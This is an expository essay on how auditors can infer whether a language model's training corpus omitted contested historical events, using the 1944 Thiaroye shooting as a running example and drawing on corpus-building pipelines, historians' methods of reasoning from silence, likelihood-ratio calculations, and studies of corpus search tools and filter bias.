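# Detecting what a language model was never shown about contested history

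## What it means for a history to be missing from a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. Its developers then train it further to answer questions. Its answers about the past depend first on the corpus. This is a problem for contested history, meaning past events that states, communities or scholars dispute, whether over their occurrence, scale, causes or names. The written record of such events is often uneven, and developers cut and reweight it further when they build a corpus. An auditor who suspects that a corpus omits an event can seldom inspect the corpus, and can usually only question the finished model and infer from its answers what the corpus contained.

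### One question, four failures

On December 1, 1944, French troops opened fire on African infantrymen who were demanding their pay at the Thiaroye camp, about 15 kilometers from Dakar in Senegal. French authorities at the time reported at least 35 dead, according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah (2025), while a committee of researchers told Senegal's president in October 2025 that the most credible estimates ran from 300 to 400. France's official toll is now 70, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). France says it has opened all its archives on the event, but French and Senegalese historians say sensitive documents remain closed. If a user asks a model how many died, a good answer would give the range of figures and the source of each.

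Four models could each fail to give that answer for a different reason. Model A's training corpus contained nothing about Thiaroye. Model B's contained a handful of pages, all repeating the colonial authorities' count. Model C was trained on plenty of text about the shooting and can complete a half-written encyclopedia sentence about it, but it does not produce the facts when asked directly. Model D learned the facts just as well, but its developer then trained it to avoid the subject.

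Different causes can produce the same answer. "I have no reliable information about that" could come from A, C or D. One-sided text would lead B to answer a flat "35", but a developer who preferred the official version could train D to give the same number. Any of the four might also invent something. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asked for a museum label on a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The model instead wrote about a fictional dam breach that killed hundreds of people. It may never have been trained on text about Kyshtym, or it may have failed to connect Kyshtym with a prompt that did not name it. Training to avoid the topic seems the least likely explanation, but it cannot be ruled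 out from the label alone.

Failed recall, Model C's problem, is common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the source, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, in different wordings and from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish facts a model failed to encode from facts it encoded but could not recall.

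Language models are worse at recalling obscure facts, even ones they have encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those, against 84.6% for the most-visited pages. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found models do better on popular facts. A wrong answer about a little-known massacre is therefore weak evidence that the corpus lacked it. The encoding figures may not hold for events that Wikipedia barely covers, since developers tend to favor Wikipedia as a source.

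Asking the model why it failed doesn't help much either. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the matching words. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, missed "unilateralism" in all 21 attempts and then replied that it did not know the word. Yet it picked the word out of four options in every ordering, and produced it 20 times out of 20 once the researchers supplied the letter u. This case was unusually clear, but across the six models, self-reports did not separate the words a model could still recognize from those it could not. The study tested dictionary words, not historical events, but the result is reason enough not to treat a model's "I don't know" as evidence about its training data.

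### How text becomes a model

Few developers describe in detail how they make a corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage behind a family of open models, with counts.

The Olmo team began by taking 104 snapshots of the public web, ending on December 31, 2024, from Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use. Anything not online by then could not be included. At this stage the corpus inherits archival silence, the gaps that arise from who wrote, kept, catalogued or destroyed documents. On Thiaroye, Afrique XXI's *Thiaroye 1944. The Final Shadows of a Colonial Massacre* cites the historian Martin Mourre's count of at least 1,400 archival sheets, but describes glaring gaps, contradictions and some plain falsehoods in them. France's president acknowledged a massacre only in November 2024, so Olmo 3's web text could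 include a few weeks of reaction to that but none of the Senegalese committee's report.

The Olmo team then filtered its 252.6 billion web documents down to 38.8 billion by removing spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English. None of these rules concerns politics, but the language rule alone would discard Radio France Internationale's French-language reporting on the Thiaroye commemorations. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an English test that only about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed.

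Some pipelines also filter by content. *AICC* (2025), which describes another web corpus, lists safety filtering with blacklists of web addresses and keywords. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports adding a classifier to detect "policy-prohibited data." A crude keyword list could unintentionally remove an account of a massacre because the account contains many violent words, and developers could use a policy classifier to remove the same page deliberately.

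Deduplication then removes repeated text. For Olmo 3, it reduced the web pool to 9.7 billion documents. It should not erase an event, because one copy stays, but it changes how often the event appears in the training data. If fifty newspapers reprinted one wire story about Thiaroye, deduplication may leave only one of those pages, while if fifty people described an event independently, most of their accounts remain.

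To choose proportions, the team then sorted the web pool into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and picked the mixture it predicted would score best on a set of benchmark tasks. That mixture favored science and software. Within a topic, the pipeline could repeat the best-graded pages up to seven times and drop the worst entirely. The final data included text from 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in 80 of those at the start, though many of the rest were duplicates. An account of Thiaroye could disappear in this process without anyone involved having a view about colonial history.

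Pretraining is the long stage in which the model is trained to predict the next word. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A shorter stage called midtraining follows, using 100 billion tokens that the Olmo 3 team selected mainly to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it declines to discuss. The developer shows the model examples of good replies, trains it to favor some replies over others, and rewards it for succeeding at set tasks.

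Omissions enter at every step up to the choice of proportions, while refusals enter mainly from post-training onward. Refusals can also enter earlier, because the Olmo team mixed sample instructions and replies into midtraining, and such material can contain refusals.

In a deployed product, the provider may also add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, or guardrails, which are separate programs that check the user's question and the model's reply. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, attribute error messages and identical canned denials to guardrails, and refusals in varied wording to the model's training. They saw only the responses, so this attribution is an assumption, though a sensible one.

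A refusal at this last layer may be unrelated to what the model learned. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an article and a report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok supplied summaries. A summary draws on the document being summarized, so a gap in the training corpus is a poor explanation for the refusal. Web search, by contrast, can hide a gap in the corpus. A product that looks up Thiaroye before it answers may give a full account even if its model's corpus contained none, and the omission will not show until someone turns the search off.

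### Omission, refusal and suppression

An omission is the absence, or near absence, of an event or viewpoint from the pretraining corpus, regardless of what the model later says. A refusal is an explicit statement by the model that it will not or cannot answer, so it is visible in the reply. Suppression is an evasive or false answer from a model that has learned the true one. It is the hardest of the three to prove because an auditor needs evidence about both the answer and what the model learned. Failed recall is a separate case, in which the corpus contained the text and nobody trained the model to withhold it, but the model does not reproduce what the text said.

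A model's refusal to answer does not show that it knows the answer. El Touny, condensing a longer classification by von Recum and colleagues, separates refusals where a model should not answer from those where it cannot. The second group includes refusals that accurately reflect a gap in the training data, where the information existed but was never included.

The same policy can produce both missing knowledge and refusals. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated Chinese safety requirements for generative AI that cover, in a single document, the assessment of training corpora, a keyword library, and a test bank of questions for the model to refuse. A later translator's note from CSET traces China's national standard for these services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), to technical documentation from February 2024. The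 standard took effect on November 1, 2025. A provider under such rules has reason to filter a topic out of the corpus and to train refusals on whatever the filter missed. When its model declines a question, an outsider cannot tell from the reply whether the provider did both, or which it did first.

### A missing event and a missing viewpoint

A missing event is fairly easy to define if the auditor has access to the corpus. The auditor can search for the place, the date and the names of the people involved, in several languages and spellings, and see whether there are many pages or hardly any. A missing viewpoint on a known event is harder to define. A corpus might hold a hundred pages on Thiaroye that all put the death toll at 35. To say that something is missing, the auditor needs a reference account that includes the higher estimates, and must also decide how much space those estimates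 deserve.

For each of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, Ortu and colleagues wrote a factual reference narrative and a revisionist one reflecting distortions that governments or ideological movements have promoted. AI judges then decided which narrative a model's answer was closer to. Under neutral prompts, 10.6% to 31.6% of answers did not align with the factual narrative, depending on the model. These answers rarely endorsed the revisionist narrative outright. More often, they mentioned the event but softened or omitted its worst facts, as did 54.5% of the non-factual answers from GPT-4.1-mini.

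Ortu and colleagues call this fault "omission", by which they mean a gap in the answer, which may or may not reflect a gap in the corpus. They suggest thin English-language documentation as one possible cause, but a study of answers cannot confirm it. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their reference narratives, since no professional historians took part and most of the sources were English-language or Western academic works. The test cannot detect the omission of anything that is also missing from the reference narrative.

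Noels and colleagues used the models' own answers as the reference. They asked 14 models about political figures and recorded whether each description mentioned details such as a person's part in an internationally proscribed crime. If a large enough share of the models mentioned a detail, they treated it as expected and called its absence elsewhere "soft censorship," without claiming that the omission was intentional. This works well for finding a model that differs from the others, but it cannot detect a gap that the models share. Models may share gaps because they learn from overlapping web crawls.

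*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how five language editions describe three events in Romanian history, including the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940. The editions can describe the same event in fundamentally different ways, and the paper does not define neutrality as a midpoint between them or as one correct version. A comparison can therefore show that the Romanian edition contains something the Russian one lacks. An auditor who calls a corpus incomplete for lacking it is making a historical judgment and has to defend it on historical grounds.

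### What an auditor can see

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the kind of investigation that is possible depends on which parts of a model the investigator can access. An auditor with black-box access, meaning access only to the model's outputs, can ask about Thiaroye in many wordings and languages, repeat each question, and compare the replies with those of other models.

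Some providers also release word probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor can use them to calculate how improbable a true sentence about Thiaroye is under the model, even if the model would never write that sentence unprompted. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that these probabilities also allow direct estimates of how a model tends to respond, which a black-box auditor can estimate only by sampling repeatedly.

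White-box access adds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and its internal activations as it processes a question. An auditor can then look for traces of knowledge that never reach the output, or retrain the model and see what knowledge appears. Access to the training corpus is separate. Many developers publish weights without the corpus, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes, and often also withhold the data mixture, the filtering pipeline and the list of rejected sources. A search of the final corpus can show that a page on Thiaroye is absent, but only the list of rejected sources can show whether the crawler never found the page or a filter removed it.

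Papers use these labels differently. *AI Forensics* counts training data as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside assurance, in which auditors get the scores behind word probabilities at the first level, subsets of the training data at the second, and the training data itself only at the third. It says that when the third level will be ready is uncertain, but that it could be early 2027 if significant investment begins soon. For now, outside researchers often work with outputs alone, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says competitive pressure is making companies more restrictive about their data.

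How much a model's answer about Thiaroye reveals about its corpus depends on how much more probable that answer is if the corpus lacked the event than if the model learned about it and either failed to recall it or was later trained to avoid it. When these probabilities are close, the answer gives the auditor almost no information about the corpus, however wrong it is about 1944.

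## How historians reason from silence

Historians use the term "argument from silence", or "inference from absence", for concluding that an event never happened because there is no trace of it, and most of them distrust this reasoning. An auditor who asks a model about Thiaroye and gets nothing useful back also has to interpret a silence, but already knows from other evidence that the shooting happened. The auditor wants to know whether the corpus contained an account of it. Historians' experience still helps, because they have studied how gaps in the record arise and when a gap is evidence of anything.

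### Where silences come from

The Haitian historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (2015, first published in 1995), identifies four moments at which silences enter history. The first is the making of sources, when somebody records an event or fails to. The second is the making of archives, when institutions collect and sort the records. The third is the making of narratives, when writers retrieve some of the facts and leave out others. The fourth is when people judge which stories are significant. Trouillot treats these moments as tools for analysis and says they overlap in practice. Telling them apart is useful because a remedy for one kind of silence may not work for another.

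One of his main cases is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born former slave who fought in the Haitian Revolution. The revolution began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue and ended in independence in 1804. In 1802 Sans Souci briefly accepted French command, then defected and fought on while Henry Christophe and other Caribbean-born generals hunted him for France. When those generals turned against France again, he refused to serve under men he thought had betrayed the cause. He eventually agreed to negotiate, and Christophe's soldiers killed him at a meeting. Christophe later became king of northern Haiti and built a palace called Sans Souci.

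Trouillot finds silences about Colonel Sans Souci at every stage. Christophe commissioned a portrait of himself, but nobody knows of any image of Sans Souci. The papers that the French commander Rochambeau preserved contain more than 50 entries on a fairly minor French general named Fressinet, 11 on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. Published accounts had given the colonel's role and rank since the late eighteenth century, but later writers seldom used these accounts and often left out even his first name. Several foreign writers traced the name of Christophe's palace to Frederick the Great's Sans Souci at Potsdam. Hubert Cole, a biographer of Christophe, noticed that the palace shared its name with an enemy the king had murdered, but treated this as irrelevant.

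A silence in the records can begin without anyone wanting to hide anything. Caribbean planters had good reason to care about slave births, which affected their supply of labor. But so many infants died that planters often found it more practical to leave a newborn out of their registers until it had survived for a while.

Documents about the Haitian Revolution as a whole were never scarce, but Trouillot argues in his chapter *An Unthinkable History* that most Europeans of the time could not conceive of slaves planning and winning a revolution. When news of the uprising reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a moderate critic of colonialism, told the French assembly that it had to be false. He argued that fifty thousand slaves could not have acted together so quickly or thought of rebelling on their own, and that French troops would have beaten them if they had.

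Later historians had ample records of what followed, including the loss of 19 French generals and of more French soldiers than died at Waterloo. Yet the *Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, which covers 1789 to 1945, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue. Trouillot calls such omissions erasure. Specialists could not ignore the revolution, but he accuses many of them of "banalization," or explaining each fact in a way that makes it seem unimportant, for example by crediting outside agitators with the slaves' decisions. The historians he criticizes held widely different political views, and he concludes that silencing on this scale does not require a conspiracy. His survey stops in the 1990s, when he already saw signs of improvement.

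### From archives to training data

Trouillot's four moments fit the building of a corpus only in part, because developers have no role in the making of sources. A corpus can include an account of Thiaroye in 1944 only if somebody wrote one and somebody later put it online. Even if a developer loosened every filter, the corpus would still lack testimony that nobody recorded.

Crawling and filtering most closely match the making of archives. They select from text that already exists, and like the planters' bookkeeping they can drop an event for procedural reasons. But an archive keeps its documents, so a historian can return to a single neglected page and build an argument on it. A model can't return to its training documents, and a fact usually has to appear in many of them before the model answers reliably about it. A single surviving letter that lets historians recover an event may therefore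 have almost no effect on a model's answers.

The making of narratives happens partly before the corpus exists, because much of a corpus consists of finished narratives such as encyclopedia articles, textbooks and news reports. A corpus full of general histories like the Penguin dictionary would reproduce their gaps even if its developer filtered out nothing. The rest happens when the model answers a question and reproduces some of what it learned. Between these two stages, developers choose how much of each kind of text the model trains on. The Olmo 3 team repeated highly graded pages, which resembles what Trouillot calls an unequal "frequency of retrieval," except that nobody at that stage is writing about the past.

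The quality grades and benchmarks that developers use to choose a training data mixture correspond only loosely to judgments of significance, because a quality classifier scores pages, while Trouillot's kings and historians judged events. Post-training comes closer, since a developer may then decide that a particular massacre is a sensitive subject.

Trouillot's point about remedies does apply to training data. He brought back Sans Souci by rearranging published evidence, but says he had no new facts to offer about the Haitian Revolution as a whole. There he had to show how the assumptions of people at the time persisted in later histories. Similarly, a developer can restore pages that a filter removed, but adding more general histories will not help if they all leave out the same thing.

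### Silences with no lost text behind them

Some gaps exist because the documents were never written. According to an essay from History News Network, slaveholders kept enslaved people from learning to read and write by threatening torture, sale or death, so scholars have to look for the experiences of the enslaved in the records of owners and traders. Hartman (2008), in *Venus in Two Acts*, notes that no autobiographical narrative survives from a woman who lived through the Middle Passage, the Atlantic crossing in a slave ship.

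Her subject is a girl whom the crew of the slave ship *Recovery* called Venus. She died on board, and in 1792 a court tried the captain, John Kimber, for killing her and another girl. The trial record mentions Venus in only a few lines, where Kimber's lawyer asks the ship's surgeon whether there was a girl of that name and whether she was in the same state as the other girl. The jury acquitted Kimber of both charges.

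Hartman considered writing a scene in which the two girls comforted each other, but decided against it because she recognized that she wanted to console herself. Her method, critical fabulation, retells the contents of legal records, ledgers and captains' logs from conflicting points of view and openly imagines what might have happened. She pairs it with what she calls narrative restraint, refusing to fill the gaps or supply an ending. She does not claim that this recovers Venus's life, and says her own writing repeats the archive's omissions because it depends on the same records.

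The historian Marisa Fuentes works from similar fragments in *Dispossessed Lives* (2016), a study of enslaved women in Bridgetown, Barbados. She starts with an advertisement that an owner wrote to get a runaway woman back, and uses it to follow the woman through the town's streets and ask what she faced there.

Nobody wrote down Venus's words, so a model's failure to quote her is not evidence that a filter removed anything, and a larger crawl would not supply them. A model that did quote her would have made the quotation up, without the open labeling that makes Hartman's imagined scenes acceptable as history. An auditor therefore has to establish that an account exists before treating a model's silence as a sign that the corpus lacked it.

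### Working around a gap

Where some record exists, historians compare collections that different people made for different reasons. Trouillot compared printed descriptions of Christophe's palace with what local guides told visitors and found that they agreed on most points of substance, including the king's elaborate waterworks. The comparison also exposed an omission by the guides, who readily explained that "sans souci" means carefree, though few volunteered that it was also the name of a man Christophe had killed.

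Historians also read a source with its purpose in mind. In a letter of July 1802, General Fressinet warned his commander, Leclerc, about "the so-called" Sans Souci. The phrase is dismissive, but the letter reports that the colonel was recruiting farm workers and surrounding a French camp. Leclerc later told Napoleon that he had lost 400 men in a single day of the offensive in September. Neither officer had any interest in building up a rebel's reputation, which makes their evidence of his strength more credible, although a general explaining his losses has a motive to make the enemy sound formidable.

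Indirect evidence can help when no document addresses the question. Nobody recorded why Christophe gave his palace the name of a dead man, Sans Souci. Trouillot found a 1786 map that shows the plantation where Sans Souci died next to the one where the palace later stood. Christophe therefore built it within yards of the killing, if not on the spot, which makes it hard to believe that the shared name is a coincidence. Trouillot also cites an oral history from the West African kingdom of Dahomey, in which a conqueror kills a ruler called Da, builds a palace over his body and names it after him. Christophe had soldiers from Dahomey and may well have known the story, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove it.

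Trouillot also treats one silence as evidence. The geographer Karl Ritter, a German speaker and an experienced observer, visited the palace eight days after Christophe's death with other Europeans who were all talking about it. He sketched the building and repeatedly called its features "European," but never mentioned Potsdam. Trouillot considers this omission the strongest evidence against a close connection between the two palaces. The argument is good because Ritter would very likely have noticed a resemblance and remarked on it.

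### When silence counts as evidence

John Lange tried in 1966 to state the conditions for arguments from silence, drawing on historians' handbooks. As Duncan (2012) summarizes them in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, a surviving document must omit the event, its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Ritter's account meets these conditions only loosely, since he did not set out to list every influence on the building. A model's reply to "What happened in Senegal in 1944?" is not a complete list either, so the absence of Thiaroye from it means little, and asking about Thiaroye directly is a fairer test.

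Duncan's title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears at night and the stable dog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that the dog could also have been asleep, drugged or busy with food, or that the witnesses could have missed a bark. Each possibility makes silence more likely even if the thief was a stranger, which weakens the inference.

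Duncan's historical case is harder. The letters of the apostle Paul, from the 50s and early 60s CE, contain no parables, no birth story and no trial of Jesus, and one could infer that Paul did not know of them. That inference assumes he would have mentioned them if he had. Duncan argues that nobody can put a number on that assumption, so readers rely on experts' judgment.

*Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) reports a similar but stricter standard from the philosopher Timothy McGrew. Anyone who argues from silence should give separate reasons to think that people at the time would have noticed the event, that they would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and come to light. This standard is hard to meet because the probabilities multiply. If each of the three is 80% likely given the ones before it, a real event has only about a 51% chance of having left a record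 known today. Even a well-placed witness can fail to mention a major event. Pliny the Younger, for example, wrote two detailed reports on the eruption of Vesuvius without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum.

Archaeologists argue from absence more freely than historians, and Wallach defends them with a model adapted from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a team digs for signs that people lived at a site in a certain period. Let α be the chance that the team finds a trace if there is one, and q the chance that a stray trace from that period lies there even though nobody lived at the site. If an inhabited site always contains traces, then the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable it is to find nothing at an empty site than at an inhabited one, is:

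(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

Fossils are hard to find. With α and q both at 0.1, the ratio is 1.1, so failing to find a particular fossil is almost no evidence that the species did not exist. A careful excavation of a settlement might have an α of 0.8. With the same q, the ratio rises to between 4 and 5, which is evidence worth taking seriously. In the 1930s a dig at Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, turned up almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many scholars accepted this as evidence that the conquest described in the Book of Joshua did not happen there, and a larger excavation 30 years later supported their conclusion.

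Wallach thinks that written sources can occasionally support the same kind of inference, and that the best candidates are intact archives of routine bureaucratic records. Trouillot's plantation registers look like such records, but a historian who took a missing entry to mean that no child was born would often be wrong. The historian needs to know what the clerk normally wrote down, as well as that the archive is intact.

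### The odds that a corpus omitted an event

An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a model. Let "absent" mean that the corpus omitted the event and "present" that it did not, and let "silent" mean that the model's reply to a direct question contains no correct detail about the event, whether the model declines, evades or invents something. Then:

odds(absent given silent) = prior odds × P(silent if absent) / P(silent if present)

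The prior odds are the auditor's odds, before questioning the model, that its corpus omitted the event. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the invented example below, the prior odds are 1 to 4, a 20% probability of omission. A model whose corpus lacked the event is silent 98% of the time and makes a lucky guess the other 2%. The two columns differ only in how often a model is silent when its corpus covered the event.

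| | Famous event | Obscure event |
|---|---|---|
| P(silent if absent) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| P(silent if present) | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood ratio | 19.6 | about 1.2 |
| Odds of omission after silence | 4.9 to 1 | about 0.3 to 1 |
| Probability of omission after silence | about 83% | about 23% |

Silence about the famous event raises the probability of omission from 20% to about 83%, because a model that had read about it would almost certainly have said something correct. Silence about the obscure event raises it only to about 23%. Wallach's figures for archaeologists who walk once across a field looking for surface objects give the same fraction as the obscure event, 0.98 over 0.80. He concludes that a single sweep is poor support for an inference from absence.

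A figure of 0.80 is plausible for an obscure event. If a model has an even chance of learning the event from the few pages that mention it, and if, having learned it, the model gives a correct detail in answer to two questions out of five, it will be silent 80% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found recall weakest for the least-visited Wikipedia pages, and many local events have no Wikipedia page at all.

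A model's silence about a famous event can be as uninformative as its silence about an obscure one if the developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject, as when a government censors it. Madsen and Yousefi, who study how people interpret missing evidence, suggest that a human source's silence often reflects a conflict of motives. A developer's choices can create the same problem even if the model has no motives. If training against a topic makes a model silent 95% of the time even though its corpus covered the event, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.03, and silence raises the auditor's estimate that the corpus omitted the event from 20% to less than 21%.

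The obvious response is to repeat the question, as archaeologists do when they walk a field several times. If the model's replies were independent, silence on five questions about the obscure event would raise the probability of omission to about 41%, but they probably aren't independent. Rewording may help if the model learned about an event and has trouble recalling it. If it was trained on too few pages about the event to learn anything, it will fail on all five questions for that same reason.

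A correct detail isn't decisive either. Archaeologists often disregard one or two stray finds, as they did with a few Bronze Age potsherds at Et-Tell. In one of Wallach's examples, stray traces are common (q is 0.5 and α is 0.8), and a find favors habitation by a ratio of only 2, while finding nothing favors an empty site by a ratio of 3. An auditor's question can similarly lead to a correct detail by hinting at the answer. A model told that colonial troops faced a pay protest at a camp in 1944 could guess that they opened fire without having read anything about Thiaroye.

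The weakest part of the calculation is the source of its numbers. Duncan's objection applies to all of them, and Wallach describes a related one from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a likelihood ratio is less objective the more it depends on background assumptions that researchers judge differently. An excavation involves few such assumptions, but a model involves many, about the crawl, the filters, the model's recall and its later training. An auditor has one advantage over a historian because some developers publish their corpora. The auditor can ask those models about events of similar obscurity that their corpora are known to cover, and measure how often silence occurs despite that coverage. The rate may differ in a model whose corpus is closed.

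The prior odds matter just as much. The example holds them at 1 to 4 in both columns to isolate the effect of the model's silence, but in practice an obscure event is more likely to be missing from the training data. An auditor who begins at even odds ends at about 55% after one silent reply, and nearly all of that comes from the prior. Contested local histories are often in this position because only a handful of pages cover the event, perhaps in a language that the filters discard, and the event goes by several names. In these cases, an auditor can learn more by improving the prior through examining the training data or the records of how developers selected it.

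## What can be learned by reading the training data and its records

A few developers publish all their training data, so an auditor can search it for Thiaroye. For other models, the auditor has to rely on records about the data, such as audits of filters, counts of websites that block crawlers, and the summaries that new laws require.

### Counting an event in an open corpus

The auditor needs a list of events from outside the corpus, because a list drawn from the corpus would omit any event the corpus lacks. The auditor can start with truth commission reports, historians' bibliographies, or the 500 contested events that Ortu and colleagues assembled. For each event, the auditor counts the matching documents and sorts them by language and web domain.

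Searching trillions of words requires an index. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Thiaroye" are then next to each other, and the program only has to find the first and the last. It halves the search range at each step, so it finds each of them in about 42 steps in Dolma 1.7, an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index 7% as large as a standard suffix array. Building this smaller index for 46 terabytes of web text took 50 days on a single machine. *The COUNT* (2026) offers counts of short word sequences in Dolma 3, the training corpus of Olmo 3. These show how often a phrase occurs, but not which pages contain it.

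*Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count medical terms, describes some practical limits of the tool. Counts depend on capitalization and on whether a space comes before the word. A query can combine at most four alternatives, and it finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. An auditor searching for a dozen spellings has to run several queries, and may count a page twice if it matches more than one query.

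Thiaroye is also a present-day suburb of Dakar, so the name alone would match a lot of local news. Adding "1944" helps, but the auditor still has to read some of the results. If 400 pages match, and 10 of the 50 that the auditor reads describe the shooting, the corpus probably has about 80 relevant pages.

Whether 80 is a small number depends on the comparison. A newspaper archive or library catalog shows how much people published about the event, while the raw web crawl shows how much the developer could have used. In a hypothetical example, a developer's filters keep 20% of English pages, and the raw crawl has 20 independently written pages about an event. If the filters treated those pages like any others, the chance of losing all 20 would be about 1% (0.8^20). Finding none in the final corpus would be good evidence that the filters were more likely to remove pages about the event than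 other pages. With only five pages, the chance would be 33%, so finding none would show little. Reprints of one article tend to pass or fail the filters together, so they can't be counted as independent pages.

Random samples are rarely useful for checking whether training data covers a single event. Pew Research Center drew 490,000 English-language pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots, enough to estimate what the crawls contain in general. But a single snapshot can contain 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If 200 of those pages mentioned an event, a random sample as large as Pew's would have less than a 5% chance of including even one of them.

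### What exact search misses

An auditor can also start from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and retrieves the documents that contain them. If an Olmo model wrote that 35 men died at Thiaroye, the tool might find training documents with the same sentence.

OLMoTrace works less well when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. It beat a competing method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower, on a 100-point scale of how high the true source ranked, because each new name interrupted the match. A paraphrased historical account poses the same problem, since it can keep the meaning while changing almost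 every word.

Euphemisms bias a count because the sides in a dispute often use different names for the same event. A search for "Thiaroye massacre" would favor pages by people who consider it a massacre, and miss a page about "the suppression of a mutiny" at a transit camp. Searching for both terms gives a rough idea of the balance between viewpoints, but some pages use the word "massacre" to deny that there was one. A count also doesn't show who published the pages, which matters because state media supply part of the Chinese text in CulturaX and Common Crawl.

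*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a pattern matcher for corpora of trillions of words that finds near matches as well as exact ones. This should help with variant spellings and similar words. But someone still has to read a page to tell whether its author accepts the higher death toll or mentions it only to dismiss it. An auditor could have a language model do this reading, but that model may have its own gaps about the event.

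### How filters remove text unevenly

Research on uneven filtering goes back to 2021, when Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. C4's developers had removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit as finding that such lists also remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the audit also showed that the list disproportionately removed African American Language. *Data Caricatures* itself found that newer open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent the dialect.

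Many developers now use trained classifiers as well as word lists, but these have biases too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also says that language identification is unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so a pipeline can discard such pages before grading their quality. An account of a rural massacre written in a local language could be removed at either stage.

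Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on sentences from 102,727 English web documents. Two were word lists, including the sexual-vocabulary list used for C4, and two were classifiers. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, they compared how often each filter flagged mentions of different groups. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of those that mentioned women, against 47.3% for men. It flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while the toxicity classifier from the Dolma pipeline flagged 8.1% of them. Two developers who use different filters could therefore keep very different text about the same region.

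Every sentence in the comparison had already failed at least one filter, so these percentages do not measure the share of all such sentences that a filter would remove. The Central American figure may rest on few examples, since a region needed only 50 sentences to qualify.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this percentage is not the filters' error rate either. The students' reasons are still relevant to contested history, since they wanted to keep 54 sentences for expressing a political viewpoint and 16 for being first-person testimony.

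These audits measured the treatment of groups and dialects, but not of historical events. An auditor can measure the treatment of events by running a published filter on pages about a contested event and on matched pages about an uncontested one.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Filters can only remove text that a crawler has collected, and many publishers now ask crawlers to stay away, using robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each crawler may visit. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that documents the sources and licenses of AI datasets, examined these files in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) for the websites behind three widely used corpora. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports the study's main result, that 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of the domains. The biggest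 sources included news sites and encyclopedias, while smaller ones were more often blogs, shops and organizations' own sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that the Initiative also found a rapid rise in restrictions over 2023 and 2024.

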